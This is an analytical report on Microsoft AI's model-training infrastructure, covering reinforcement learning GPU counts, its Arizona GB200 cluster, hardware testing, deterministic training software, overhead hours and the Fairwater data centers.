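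MAI's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 GB300s, equivalent to about 12,000 H100s. Of the GB300s, 4,096 generated attempts at problems and 768 updated the model. The job used about 60 percent as many GPUs as the pre-training of MAI-Base-1.

Generation took more than five times as many chips as learning, even though generating a token takes only a third as many operations as learning from it. This is largely because a model has to write its answers one token at a time, and in long answers the chip's memory is the limit, so its arithmetic circuits are often idle. MAI's largest job also ran in 16 bits throughout, because small numerical differences between the generating chips and the learning chips can make training unstable.

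MAI also discards many of the attempts. For each problem, its software first generates 16 attempts and drops the problem if fewer than 5 percent or more than 80 percent succeed, because a model learns little from problems that are too hard or too easy for it. For the remaining problems, it generates 128 more attempts and applies a similar filter. It later discards attempts from versions of the model that have become too old. Generating the discarded attempts takes GPU time, but a count of the tokens the model learned from excludes them, so GPU-hours are a better measure of reinforcement learning than FLOP.

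Microsoft hasn't said how long the job ran, so its GPU-hours are unknown. The job would have needed 36 days to match the 4.2 million GPU-hours of MAI-Base-1's main run. MAI says its runs lasted thousands of steps, with the math and science run the longest, so it is conceivable that the job ran for about that long, but it could also have been much shorter.

Even a very long job would leave the total for MAI-Thinking-1 below 10^26 FLOP. If all 4,864 GPUs ran for 100 days at 20 percent utilization, which is generous for chips that mostly generate text, they would perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The model's total, including pre-training, would still be below 3 × 10^25.

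The experiments before a big run also use computing that is easy to overlook, and Microsoft AI (MAI) gives enough detail to estimate how much one of them takes. Its ladder of test models has eight sizes, from 365 million active parameters to 35.6 billion. When MAI tests a change to the architecture, it usually trains on 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. At that rate, training the six smallest models, up to 6.1 billion active parameters, would take 4 to 8 × 10^22 FLOP, around 1 percent of the main run of MAI-Base-1. A hundred such tests would use about as much computing as the run itself. MAI went through five major versions of the design before MAI-Base-1 and adopted many smaller changes, but it does not say how many tests it ran, including those that failed.

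Microsoft has described only the pre-training of MAI-Base-2. The model is meant to be the base for MAI's next generation of products, so it will also need reinforcement learning. If MAI uses the same proportion of GPUs as before, the largest reinforcement learning job would need about 9,500 GPUs, which would be unavailable for pre-training the next base model while the job ran.

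## How the Arizona training cluster works

MAI trained MAI-Base-1 on a cluster in the Phoenix area of Arizona. Its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 says that the model was trained primarily on infrastructure Microsoft owns in Phoenix, and that the main pre-training run took place at a single site. The report doesn't explicitly say that this site was in Phoenix, but the main run was the largest job it describes, so "primarily" would be an odd word if the run had taken place elsewhere.

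The report gives no address for the cluster. It mentions that Microsoft is partnering with the City of Goodyear, west of Phoenix, on a municipal water storage facility, as part of the more than $50 million Microsoft has committed to public water systems. The water project is not evidence that the cluster is in Goodyear, though it could be there.

MAI planned the cluster around "usable training capacity", the share of the delivered hardware that it could schedule, keep healthy, run at high utilization and recover quickly after failures. For MAI-Base-1, only about 16 percent of the installed GPUs' peak speed went to useful arithmetic. Much of the engineering at the site is meant to raise that percentage.

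### Racks, networks and buildings

A GB200 rack contains 18 machines with four GPUs each. NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, joins all 72 GPUs. MAI connects the racks with InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. It can connect thousands of machines but carries far less data per GPU than NVLink, so MAI tries to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack.

The model's experts produce most of this traffic. MAI spread the 512 experts in each expert layer over 64 GPUs in one rack, eight per GPU. A token may need experts on several of these GPUs, so the GPUs exchange data at every expert layer. Each rack trains its own copy of the model on different text. After each batch, the racks combine their corrections to the parameters over InfiniBand so the copies stay identical.

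Even with this division of labor, InfiniBand can slow the training run. When MAI enlarged the model from 23 to 35 billion active parameters, GPU memory became tight. At first, MAI had each GPU store only a slice of the parameters and fetch the rest from other racks when needed, so the GPUs spent part of every step waiting for the network. MAI fixed this by moving some intermediate results to the memory of the neighboring CPUs, which freed enough GPU memory to keep the parameters there between uses.

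MAI used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight (two machines) as spares in case of failures. The run on 8,192 GPUs therefore occupied 128 racks containing 9,216 GPUs. At 120 kilowatts per rack, the figure in Suleyman's essay, those racks would draw about 15 megawatts, or 1.5 percent of the gigawatt he said Microsoft needed.

The 16 percent is the product of three figures: the run used 89 percent of the GPUs in its racks, had 90 percent goodput, and reached about 20 percent utilization when nothing was going wrong (0.89 × 0.90 × 0.20 ≈ 0.16). Low utilization caused by far the biggest loss. Raising goodput to 100 percent would have sped up the run by a ninth, while raising utilization from 20 to 30 percent would have sped it up by half.

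MAI divides each site into clusters, typically one per building, and manages them with Kubernetes, a widely used open-source program that assigns work to machines. MAI designed its large jobs so that they can extend beyond one cluster, and every machine can send data directly to every other. MAI-Base-1 ran on a "single logical cluster", which probably means a single building. The run is therefore weak evidence that MAI can train efficiently across several buildings, which a much larger model might require.

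### One type of chip at one site

MAI also had H100s and GB300s when it trained MAI-Base-1, but it kept them out of the main run. MAI explains that a single type of chip, a stable network layout and nearby storage made the run more predictable. If a training run goes badly on mixed hardware, it's harder to tell whether the model or the hardware caused the problem.

Mixing chips would also have slowed the run. The racks have to finish each batch before they can combine their results, so the others have to wait for the slowest group of GPUs unless it gets less text to process. NVLink connects only eight GPUs in each H100 machine, so spreading the experts over 64 H100s would have taken eight machines and moved the heaviest traffic onto InfiniBand. GB300s would have fitted in more easily, since their racks have the same layout and 16-bit speed.

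This choice made the run smaller. If MAI still had all 15,000 H100s from its first language model, adding them to the 8,192 GB200s would have raised the peak speed by about 70 percent, although the gain in practice would have been much smaller. MAI still used its other chips, and its largest reinforcement learning job ran on GB300s. But as long as MAI trains this way, its largest pre-training run is limited to its largest uniform cluster, however many GPUs it has in total. Using a single site also means one serious power or network failure could stop the whole run.

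### Testing hardware and returning it to service

Hardware failures are routine at this scale. In an earlier run, when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, it had 419 failures in 54 days, or one every three hours, according to slides from a talk on sam.onl (2026). Automation handled 99 percent of the recoveries.

MAI tries to find faulty hardware before running jobs on it, a process it calls certification. Certification begins with tests of single machines, which put a heavy load on the GPUs, processors, memory, network adapters and NVLink connections for long periods because some faults don't appear in a quick check. For example, the tests can reveal memory that needs constant error correction or a GPU that slows down when it shouldn't.

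The machines in a rack then run the kind of group communication used in training, which exposes faulty NVLink connections. These tests were important for the new GB200 and GB300 racks. MAI found multiple racks with fewer than 16 healthy machines and excluded them from large training runs. The threshold fits the model's design, because MAI spreads the experts over 64 GPUs, the number in 16 machines. A rack with 15 healthy machines has only 60 working GPUs, so it can't hold a copy of the model in the standard arrangement. MAI doesn't say how many racks it excluded, so the 16 percent calculated above leaves them out and is somewhat too generous as a share of everything delivered.

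MAI also tests the InfiniBand links between racks, including the central switches that it can't test from a single rack. Because these tests tie up many machines, MAI runs them only when it installs equipment, checks the network or investigates a problem, not every time a machine comes back from repair.

Software continues to monitor each machine after it passes certification. It tracks temperatures, power, error codes, memory errors and the state of the network links, and it can take a machine out of service automatically. If the problem looks temporary, the system may reboot the machine. Otherwise it sends a report to the vendor or the data center's maintenance staff. Once a machine is repaired, the software configures it, labels it with its location and certifies it again, as it would a new machine, before any job can use it. MAI decommissions machines that can't be fixed.

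The second round of testing is meant to catch machines that keep failing. A technician might replace a cable, see the machine start normally and mark the repair as done, even though the fault is in a GPU that fails only after hours of heavy use. Without the second test, that machine could rejoin a job running on thousands of others and interrupt it again.

### Keeping large jobs together

A cluster can have plenty of free GPUs and still have no room for a large run. Each rack has 18 machines and pre-training needs 16 of them, so three single-machine jobs make a rack unusable for pre-training. In the worst case, 384 of these jobs, three in each of 128 racks, would block a run the size of MAI-Base-1 while occupying 17 percent of the machines.

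MAI's scheduling software is designed to avoid this. It labels each machine with its rack and location at startup, then uses the labels to run each large job on machines that are close together. It also gives each queue of jobs a set of preferred racks and fills those before using others. Jobs can run on idle racks reserved for another queue, but the software can return those racks when that queue needs them.

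The flexibility matters because MAI uses the same kinds of hardware for experiments, reinforcement learning, evaluation and inference. Strict reservations would leave racks idle whenever the team holding them had nothing to run. But taking back borrowed racks can interrupt the borrower's work, so the software can't remove the conflict between one large run and many smaller ones.

### YOLO, MAI's training software

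MAI wrote its own training software, called YOLO ("You Only Launch Once"). YOLO divides the model among the GPUs, feeds it data, updates its parameters and saves progress. MAI uses it for pre-training and for the learning part of reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) gives "self-sufficiency across the entire stack" as a reason to build such tools in-house. MAI is not fully self-sufficient, since YOLO is built on PyTorch, the open-source software that many other AI developers use, and MAI buys the GPUs from Nvidia.

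A long run has to restart many times, so YOLO regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete record of the run that includes the parameters, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generators. After a failure, the GPUs load the latest checkpoint and repeat whatever they had done since it was saved.

Saving a trillion-parameter model could easily hold up training, so YOLO copies the data from the GPUs into the host machines' memory, and a separate process writes it to storage while training continues. Changes to PyTorch's checkpoint code made saving more than ten times faster. Keeping the storage in the same data center also speeds up restarts. When many GPUs need the same data, YOLO reads it once and distributes it over the network, because thousands of simultaneous requests could overload a storage server. Standby processes are already running, so they can take over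 from failed ones without a new setup.

### Why repeatable arithmetic matters

MAI made pre-training exactly repeatable, so two runs with the same hardware layout, settings and software produce models identical down to the last bit. This is difficult because computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds along the way. Suppose it keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits but still round, and they often add partial results as those results arrive, in no fixed order. The tiny differences this causes can grow over thousands of training steps.

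YOLO fixes the order. It also fixes the order of the training data and how the model chooses between experts with equal scores. MAI also turned off a feature that lets the NVLink switches add numbers for the GPUs, although this slowed communication.

The main benefit of repeatability is that it helps engineers detect errors. A defective chip can occasionally return a wrong number without crashing or reporting a fault, and the error then spreads to every copy of the model. On a system that isn't repeatable, engineers can't easily distinguish such an error from normal variation. After a restart, MAI can compare the repeated steps with its records from before the failure, and any difference means something is wrong. It also runs standard test configurations after software changes to check that an edit meant only to increase speed hasn't altered the results.

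Repeatability also helps with research. MAI chooses its designs by comparing many small models, and the comparisons are more convincing if the same setup always gives the same result. The results still depend partly on luck, since a different random starting point would produce a different model.

MAI accepted lower utilization in return for repeatability. For example, the repeatable version of the existing attention software was slow on GB200s. MAI wrote a replacement that made each training step about 6 percent faster, and later switched to a newer version that improved on it by another 14 percent. MAI doesn't say how much repeatability slows training overall, so it's unclear how much of the gap between 20 percent utilization and the peak it explains. The guarantee of repeatability holds only for a fixed hardware layout, which gives MAI another reason not to mix chips or change the number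 of racks during a run.

### Where the 51 hours went

Overhead took up 51 of the main run's 510 hours, or about a tenth. In the other 459 hours, the 8,192 GPUs processed 30 trillion tokens, an average of about 2,200 tokens per second per GPU and 18 million per second for the whole cluster. At that speed, they could have processed another 3.3 trillion tokens in the 51 hours of overhead, almost as many as MAI used in the first stage of mid-training.

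Microsoft AI divides most of the overhead into three categories:

| Cause | Hours | Share of overhead | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdowns while training continued | 18 | 35% | 3.5% |
| Time when the job was not training | 14 | 27% | 2.7% |
| Repeated work after restarts | 6.5 | 13% | 1.3% |
| Not itemized | 12.5 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Total | 51 | 100% | 10% |

The shares here are recalculated from the hours. The technical report lists repeated work as 15 percent of overhead, but 6.5 out of 51 hours is about 13 percent. The report's other two percentages match a total of 51 hours, so the mistake is probably in the 15 percent or the 6.5 hours. This makes little difference overall. The 12.5 unexplained hours matter more because they could change the ranking. If most of them were spent on restarts, for instance, stoppages would have caused more overhead than slowdowns.

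Slowdowns are the largest category that Microsoft AI names, at 18 hours of lost progress. The GPUs could have been running slowly for much longer than that. Running at half speed for 36 hours loses 18 hours, as does running about 4 percent too slowly from start to finish. The slowdowns were caused by checkpoints, a degraded network, memory shortages, and intermittent hardware problems.

Slowdowns probably became the top problem because MAI had already dealt with many of the interruptions. A crash is obvious, and software can respond to it within minutes, but a link running at half its normal speed may not trigger any alarm. Because the GPUs have to wait for one another, a single slow link can delay all 8,192 of them. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) reports that the slowest data transfers largely determine the speed of very large training jobs. MAI came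 to treat a drop in utilization as an incident to investigate, even when the job was still running.

The model itself can cause a similar delay. If a batch contains a lot of code, the router may send unusually many tokens to a few experts, and the other GPUs must wait for the ones holding those experts to finish. MAI noticed such imbalances early in the run, when they coincided with brief spikes in the model's prediction errors. MAI didn't intervene, and the model recovered each time.

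Frequent checkpoints reduce the work that the GPUs have to repeat after a failure, but each checkpoint slows training a little. Some of the 18 hours in the table may therefore come from the checkpoints that kept repeated work down to 6.5 hours.

If MAI's GPUs failed at the same rate as Meta's, MAI would have had about 80 failures in 510 hours. Its 20.5 hours of stoppages and repeated work would then average about 15 minutes per failure. The actual figure could be quite different, since MAI doesn't publish a count of failures and its GB200s may fail more or less often than Meta's H100s. But even with only 20 failures, the average would have been about an hour, which is still quick for a job on 2,048 machines.

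### What changed with 16,000 GPUs

MAI doubled the number of GPUs for MAI-Base-2, which should make failures about twice as frequent. At Meta's rate, 16,000 GPUs would have nearly 300 failures during the 38-day run. If each failure still wasted 15 minutes, stoppages and repeated work would take up about 8 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for MAI-Base-1. If other losses stayed the same, goodput would fall from 90 to about 86 percent.

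Goodput doesn't necessarily fall as a run grows. Microsoft AI (MAI) says MAI-Base-1 had less overhead than MAI's earlier, smaller pre-training runs because better software more than made up for the overhead from the additional hardware. Utilization initially fell from 22 to 16 percent when MAI moved from 4,096 to 8,192 GPUs. But MAI changed the model at the same time and attributes the drop mainly to the new model's smaller experts, which the GPUs processed less efficiently. Further improvements raised utilization to 20 percent.

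For MAI-Base-2, the published totals give only the average over the full 38 days, about 18 percent of peak speed. This average is utilization multiplied by goodput, and different combinations can produce it:

| | Average over the whole run | Goodput | Utilization in normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-1 | 17% | 90% | 18.5% |
| MAI-Base-2, if goodput stayed the same | 18% | 90% | 20% |
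| MAI-Base-2, if failures doubled at the same cost | 18% | 86% | 21% |
| MAI-Base-2, if goodput fell sharply | 18% | 80% | 23% |

The utilization figures in the table exclude attention computation, so the figure for MAI-Base-1 is below the 20 percent that MAI measured.

Even the last row is possible, because MAI improved the expert layers so much that faster arithmetic could have hidden a considerable increase in time lost to failures. Le Monde Informatique attributes the improvement to better handling of memory and uneven loads. MAI also used experts in every layer of MAI-Base-2, instead of every other layer, so the improvement affected more of the model.

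The larger run also brought new communication problems. MAI switched to Muon, a method of updating the parameters that needs fewer training steps but works on whole tables of numbers at a time. When those tables are split among many GPUs, the GPUs have to bring the pieces together, and Le Monde Informatique reports that MAI had to make several changes to limit this traffic.

If MAI again used 64 GPUs per rack, MAI-Base-2 needed about 250 racks, drawing around 30 megawatts. Microsoft already has networks for much larger jobs. Sur describes a design that connects well over 100,000 GPUs with only two layers of switches, spreads data over many paths and routes around failures without stopping the job. OpenAI and Microsoft use it in their largest training clusters. However, MAI's description of its own cluster doesn't mention the design, and MAI would have to show that YOLO runs as well on such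 a network as on InfiniBand.

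## Which other Microsoft data centers could train its own models

Microsoft has such networks in its Fairwater data centers, one near Atlanta and one in Wisconsin. Each site probably holds more than ten times as many GPUs as MAI used for MAI-Base-2. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* names both OpenAI and MAI's Superintelligence Team as users of the network that joins the sites. It doesn't mention how many GPUs either gets, or whether MAI has trained a model there.

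Most of Microsoft's other data centers are unsuitable because their networks are too small. Lockwood thinks a standard Azure cluster has 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs on one InfiniBand network. That figure is uncertain because Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said 1,000 to 2,000 servers with several GPUs in each, and Lockwood is correcting him. Connecting 10,000 or more GPUs takes a third layer of switches, which costs extra and helps only with training.

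Microsoft's older training clusters are too slow. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* puts the first major one, in Iowa, at about 25,000 A100s, a chip from 2020. At 312 teraFLOPS per A100, that equals only 7,900 H100s, well under half of what MAI-Base-1 ran on. The Iowa cluster may no longer exist. In October 2026, Lockwood noticed 19,200 A100s for sale on eBay with a part that only Microsoft uses, and guessed from the seller's location that they came from Iowa.

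The table sorts the remaining sites by how strong the evidence is that MAI uses them. "Stated" means Microsoft has said MAI uses the hardware. "Implied" means Microsoft has connected MAI with the site in some looser way. "Assumed" means the site has suitable chips, or an outsider has guessed that MAI uses it.

Most of the numbers come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a page on each large data center, including *Microsoft Goodyear*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Epoch models each site using satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate its power, computing and cost (*Methodology*). For some sites it works from the cooling equipment, which is visible from above and has to remove roughly as much heat as the chips produce. The GPU counts below are Epoch's H100-equivalents divided by 2.5, because one GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s. Power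 figures under 50 megawatts (MW) are the number of racks times 120 kilowatts.

| Evidence for MAI | Site | Chips | Power | Opened | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Phoenix area, probably Goodyear | 205,000 H100-equivalents, perhaps 58,000 H100s and 59,000 GB200s | 202 MW | In stages, April 2023 to September 2025 | MAI, probably OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Stated, without a location | MAI's GB300s | At least 4,864 GB300s | About 9 MW | By June 2026 | MAI | Microsoft AI |
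| Implied | Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 H100-equivalents, or about 308,000 GB200s | 636 MW | Half in October 2025, half around June 2026 | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Microsoft, Epoch AI |
| Implied | Fairwater Wisconsin | 446,000 H100-equivalents, or about 178,000 GB200s | 369 MW | April 2026 | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Microsoft, Epoch AI |
| Assumed, apart from a press report on Nebius | Capacity rented from CoreWeave, Oracle, Nebius and others | No total published | Unknown | Various | Mostly unknown | SemiAnalysis |
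| Assumed | Loughton, England | 23,040 Blackwell GPUs | About 38 MW | Planned for early 2027, canceled | None | Lockwood |
| None | First large GB300 cluster | 4,608 GB300s | About 8 MW | October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft |

The power column covers only the computing equipment, not cooling. Epoch AI warns that a data center can run many workloads at once or have several users, so the sites in the table may not be available for one large job.

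### The supposed 100,000-GPU cluster in Arizona

MAI is sometimes said to have a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in Arizona. Lockwood writes in notes that Suleyman "implied" this in 2026 and that the cluster "may be" in Arizona. The claim is based on Suleyman's April essay on computing.

In the version on his own website, Suleyman writes of the industry as a whole that frontier labs have always had more GPUs than they enter in public speed tests, and that clusters of "100,000s of GPUs and upward are now normal". Below that is a photograph captioned "A Microsoft data center in Arizona", which Lockwood thinks shows the Goodyear complex. Suleyman doesn't say how many GPUs that site has or that MAI uses it. In the same month, he told the Financial Times that Microsoft could not yet build models at the largest scale, which would have been a strange thing to say if MAI had 100,000 GB200s on one network.

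Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough check of whether such a cluster would fit at Goodyear, where it counts four operating buildings. The first two, opened in April 2023 and January 2025, together have 58,000 H100-equivalents. The other two, open since September 2025, have 147,000. Epoch thinks the site has both H100s and B200-generation chips. If the H100s are in the older pair of buildings, the newer pair has about 59,000 GB200s. A calculation from power gives a similar number, since 121 MW would run about 860 racks of 140 kilowatts each, or 62,000 GPUs.

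Goodyear may well have more than 100,000 GPUs, but they span two generations and four buildings. MAI keeps its large pre-training runs to one type of chip, which would limit a run at Goodyear to the roughly 59,000 newer GPUs.

At the efficiency of MAI-Base-2, about 60,000 GB200s could perform 10^26 FLOP in six weeks, and the planned cluster of September 2025 was equivalent to 36,000 to 59,000 GB200s. By Epoch's numbers, Microsoft may already have had enough hardware in Goodyear for such a run when MAI trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 GPUs. But MAI presumably didn't have the rest of the site to itself, since Epoch lists OpenAI as a likely user. MAI also needs GPUs for experiments and reinforcement learning, and it would have had to run the job across two buildings.

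According to Epoch AI, Microsoft "indicated" in May 2026 that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 in Goodyear. MAI's technical report gives the location of the hardware only as Phoenix and mentions Goodyear in connection with water. If the known cluster is elsewhere around Phoenix, the estimates for Goodyear are of little use for judging MAI's computing power.

The Goodyear site is growing, but probably too slowly to matter for 2027. In April 2026, Epoch saw what looked like foundations for two more buildings. Epoch assumes that the later buildings in Wisconsin take about two years from grading the land to opening. At a similar pace, the new Goodyear buildings would open in 2028.

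### How Fairwater differs from the Arizona cluster

Microsoft designed Fairwater so that one job can use a whole site. The GPU racks are stacked across two stories to keep cables short. Liquid cooling lets Microsoft pack the racks tightly, at about 140 kilowatts each, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). The chips are GB200s and GB300s, in the same 72-GPU racks that MAI already uses.

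Fairwater connects its racks with Ethernet, the ordinary standard for data centers, while MAI's known cluster uses InfiniBand. Fairwater's network has just two layers of switches, and each GPU has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection. Microsoft runs its own operating system on the switches and can buy them from several suppliers. Lockwood adds that the network uses MRC, the system Sur describes for spreading data over many paths.

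Two layers of switches would normally connect far too few GPUs for a site this large. A typical switch has 64 ports at 800 gigabits. In a network where every GPU can send at full speed, each lower-layer switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for the upper layer, so the maximum is 64 × 32 = 2,048 GPUs. Lockwood worked out that Microsoft must split the ports. Splitting each port into eight 100-gigabit ports gives a switch 512 ports and raises the maximum to 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs. Each GPU would then divide its connection among eight such networks running in parallel.

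That is fewer than the roughly 178,000 GPUs that Epoch's figures suggest for the first building in Wisconsin. Epoch's estimate might be too high, or Microsoft might allow some network congestion so that it can connect more GPUs. Microsoft claims "hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single flat network". The difference hardly matters for MAI, since even 131,072 GPUs would be eight times as many as it used for MAI-Base-2.

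Electricity is a harder problem at this scale. During training, all the GPUs calculate and then wait for the network at the same time, so an entire site's power draw can swing within seconds. Microsoft reduces these swings by giving the GPUs extra work during lulls and having them limit their own power, and it smooths out the rest with energy stored on site.

At Atlanta, Microsoft also left out backup generators and batteries for the GPUs because it considers the local grid reliable enough. It aims for 99.99 percent availability, which would mean an average of about five and a half minutes without power during a 38-day run. A training job can restart from a checkpoint after a short outage, but it always loses more time than the outage lasts.

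### How many GPUs the Fairwater sites have

Atlanta was the first to open. QTS, a data center developer, built the site, and Microsoft leases it and owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that two buildings with a total of 388,000 H100-equivalents began operating in October 2025, and that two more nearly doubled that total in June 2026. The June date is less certain because Epoch's latest high-resolution satellite image, from May, still shows equipment around one of the new buildings. If the second pair opened late, Atlanta had only the first pair's GB200s in the summer, about 155,000 instead of 308,000.

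Microsoft described its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites as a connected "superfactory" in November 2025, but Wisconsin wasn't operating yet. In April 2026, Nadella announced on X that it was going live ahead of schedule, Wccftech reported. Epoch AI counts one building there as operational since then and expects the second in February 2027. The second building would bring the site to 889,000 H100-equivalents, or about 356,000 GB200s, early enough for a large training run that year.

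However, Epoch's forecasts for Wisconsin have changed a lot. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025) projected that the site would draw 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, but called its estimates for this site more speculative than usual. Satellite images from May 2026 showed that Microsoft had redesigned part of the site with nine smaller buildings. Epoch AI now expects only 737 MW of computing equipment at the end of 2027, then 2,263 MW in May 2028. The older figure seems to cover the whole site, not just computing equipment, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the capacity is now expected after the end of 2027.

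Even the February date is partly a guess. Epoch based it on the time between the construction starts of the first and second buildings, and on a Microsoft spokesperson's remark in March 2025 that the first phase was on schedule. The regional grid operator had planned for 1,480 MW of demand from Microsoft in the area in 2026, about twice what Epoch expects from the two buildings combined.

If Epoch's other dates are right, the two Fairwater sites had about 486,000 GPUs combined in late 2026. The cluster Suleyman described in September 2025 would take up only 20 to 33 percent of Wisconsin's first building. At the speed MAI achieved with MAI-Base-2, it could use that building to repeat the run in about three and a half days. Microsoft therefore has enough suitable hardware, and a run many times the size of MAI-Base-2 depends mainly on whether MAI gets a large enough block of it for long enough.

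### Who trains at Fairwater

The best evidence that MAI uses Fairwater is one sentence in Microsoft's November 2025 article. Microsoft writes that the network will connect several sites, which "all work together to support OpenAI, the Microsoft AI Superintelligence Team", Copilot and other work. The team was then less than a week old, so Microsoft evidently intended it to be a user from the beginning.

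But the sentence is about the whole network, including sites that Microsoft hadn't built. In *Infinite scale*, published the same day, Microsoft says it also connects Atlanta to "prior generations of AI supercomputers". The sentence would still be true if MAI trained all its models in Arizona and used Fairwater only to run experiments or finished models.

MAI's technical report describes an InfiniBand network, which also suggests that MAI had not moved its largest runs to Fairwater by June 2026. Suleyman announced a working GB200 cluster in November 2025, a few weeks after Atlanta opened with the same chips, but the report places the hardware in Phoenix.

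Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as "likely" users of the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites. It thinks each site probably provides computing for OpenAI's training but makes no similar guess about MAI's, so it remains unclear from Epoch's pages whether Microsoft could train its own models at either site.

### Training across sites

Microsoft has connected its AI sites with a dedicated fiber network called the AI WAN (wide area network). The company says it has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber, some of it new and some repurposed. It says it built the sites so far apart because of the availability of land and power. Russinovich said that training across several regions had to be possible, and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because others had not reached Microsoft's scale.

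Distance is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because only the corrections to the parameters would have to travel between sites, once per batch. The two Fairwater sites are about 1,100 kilometers apart, which light in a fiber covers in five or six milliseconds. That delay would be far too long for the traffic between experts, but MAI keeps that traffic inside a rack.

MAI-Base-1's training run gives a rough estimate of how much data the link would have to carry. Each batch contained 134 million tokens, and the cluster processed 18 million tokens per second, so a batch took a little over seven seconds. Two such clusters at different sites would take just under four. In that time, each site would have to send the other a correction for each of a trillion parameters. MAI stores each correction in 4 bytes, so each site would send about 4 terabytes per batch. That requires about 9 terabits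 per second, which is less than a single modern pair of fibers can carry.

The estimate is optimistic because the racks finish most of their corrections near the end of a batch, so the link would have to be faster than this average or the GPUs would have to wait. A larger model would also have more corrections to send. Still, bandwidth alone doesn't seem to rule out training across sites.

MAI probably won't need to train a model across several sites soon. It prefers one site and a fixed hardware layout, partly to keep its arithmetic repeatable, and a single Fairwater building already has more GPUs than the planned cluster. The connection between sites is more useful to MAI for moving other work elsewhere to free up a building.

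### Why the first GB300 cluster wasn't MAI's

In October 2025, Microsoft announced the first large production cluster of GB300s. According to Lockwood, it had 64 racks with 4,608 GPUs. Microsoft's announcement gave the size as "more than 4,600 NVIDIA GB300 NVL72", which seems to describe over 4,600 racks, or more than 330,000 GPUs, because NVL72 is the name of the 72-GPU rack.

Microsoft's GB300 NVL72 cluster was for OpenAI, mainly for inference. In Nvidia's own announcement, *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*, Buck calls it "purpose-built for OpenAI’s most demanding AI inference workloads". It also uses InfiniBand, which doesn't match the network Microsoft has described for Fairwater.

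MAI also had GB300s by June 2026, almost certainly not the ones in the October cluster. Its largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864, which is 256 more than that cluster contained. That total also equals exactly 76 racks of 64 GPUs, and MAI used 64 per rack in pre-training. Unless Microsoft had enlarged the October cluster and given it to MAI, MAI was using another one.

MAI says its GB200 and GB300 clusters are in data centers that Microsoft runs itself, but doesn't say which ones. Besides that reinforcement learning job, MAI used GB300s for development and to prepare its software for the next generation of hardware. It might have been preparing to pre-train on them, though MAI-Base-2 ran on GB200s a few months later. GB300s would not have made MAI-Base-2's 16-bit arithmetic any faster, but they have more memory, and in Azure's version each GPU's network connection is twice as fast.

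In the October announcement, Microsoft also called the cluster the first of many and said it planned to deploy hundreds of thousands of GB300 GPUs worldwide. It said that both OpenAI and Microsoft already trained frontier models on "massive clusters" of GB200s in Azure. That supports the evidence from Arizona that Microsoft was using such chips for its own training, but it doesn't show how many of the new GB300s would go to MAI.

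### Rented GPUs

Microsoft also rents GPUs from other companies. SemiAnalysis reports contracts worth billions of dollars with CoreWeave and Oracle, in addition to the data centers Microsoft built or leased in 2024 and 2025. Its other suppliers include Nebius, Nscale and IREN. CoreWeave, Nebius and similar firms that specialize in renting out AI chips are known as neoclouds. Maginative's *Microsoft Deploys World's First Production GB300 Supercluster for OpenAI* describes these contracts as a way for Microsoft to secure supply for projects that need many GPUs.

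The Nebius contract is the most relevant to MAI. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that it would give Microsoft more than 100,000 GB300s for internal teams that build language models and a consumer assistant. If that is right, MAI may have access to more GPUs through Nebius than through Goodyear. But Bloomberg didn't specify how many are for building language models and how many are for running the assistant. The total also doesn't show how many are on one network. A hundred thousand GPUs split into blocks of 10,000 would be excellent for experiments and reinforcement learning, but couldn't pre-train a model larger than MAI-Base-2 in a reasonable time.

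Microsoft hasn't publicly linked any of MAI's large runs to rented hardware. MAI ran its main pre-training of MAI-Base-1 on Microsoft's own infrastructure. It also carefully tests machines and arranges jobs by rack, which would be harder to do in another company's building. Renting can still help MAI if Microsoft moves customers' work to rented GPUs and frees its own for MAI.

Rented capacity can also fail to arrive. Microsoft had planned to use a 23,040-GPU Blackwell cluster that Nscale was to build in Loughton, near London, and open in the first quarter of 2027. It would have had 320 racks and 44 percent more GPUs than MAI used for MAI-Base-2. Microsoft canceled the project in October 2026 because Nscale could not get power to the site before 2030, according to Lockwood. He doesn't connect the cluster with MAI, so the cancellation doesn't reduce MAI's known capacity, but it leaves Microsoft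 with 23,040 fewer GPUs to divide among all its users in 2027.

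## How Microsoft's scale compares with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

At the end of 2025, Microsoft owned more AI computing power than any company except Google, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none. But the largest training run MAI has described is probably between a twentieth and a quarter the size of the largest runs at other labs.

### The largest training run

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter and token counts of their leading models, so outsiders can't apply the rule of thumb to those models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Nobody seems to have published an estimate with an error range for any flagship model the three labs released in 2026.

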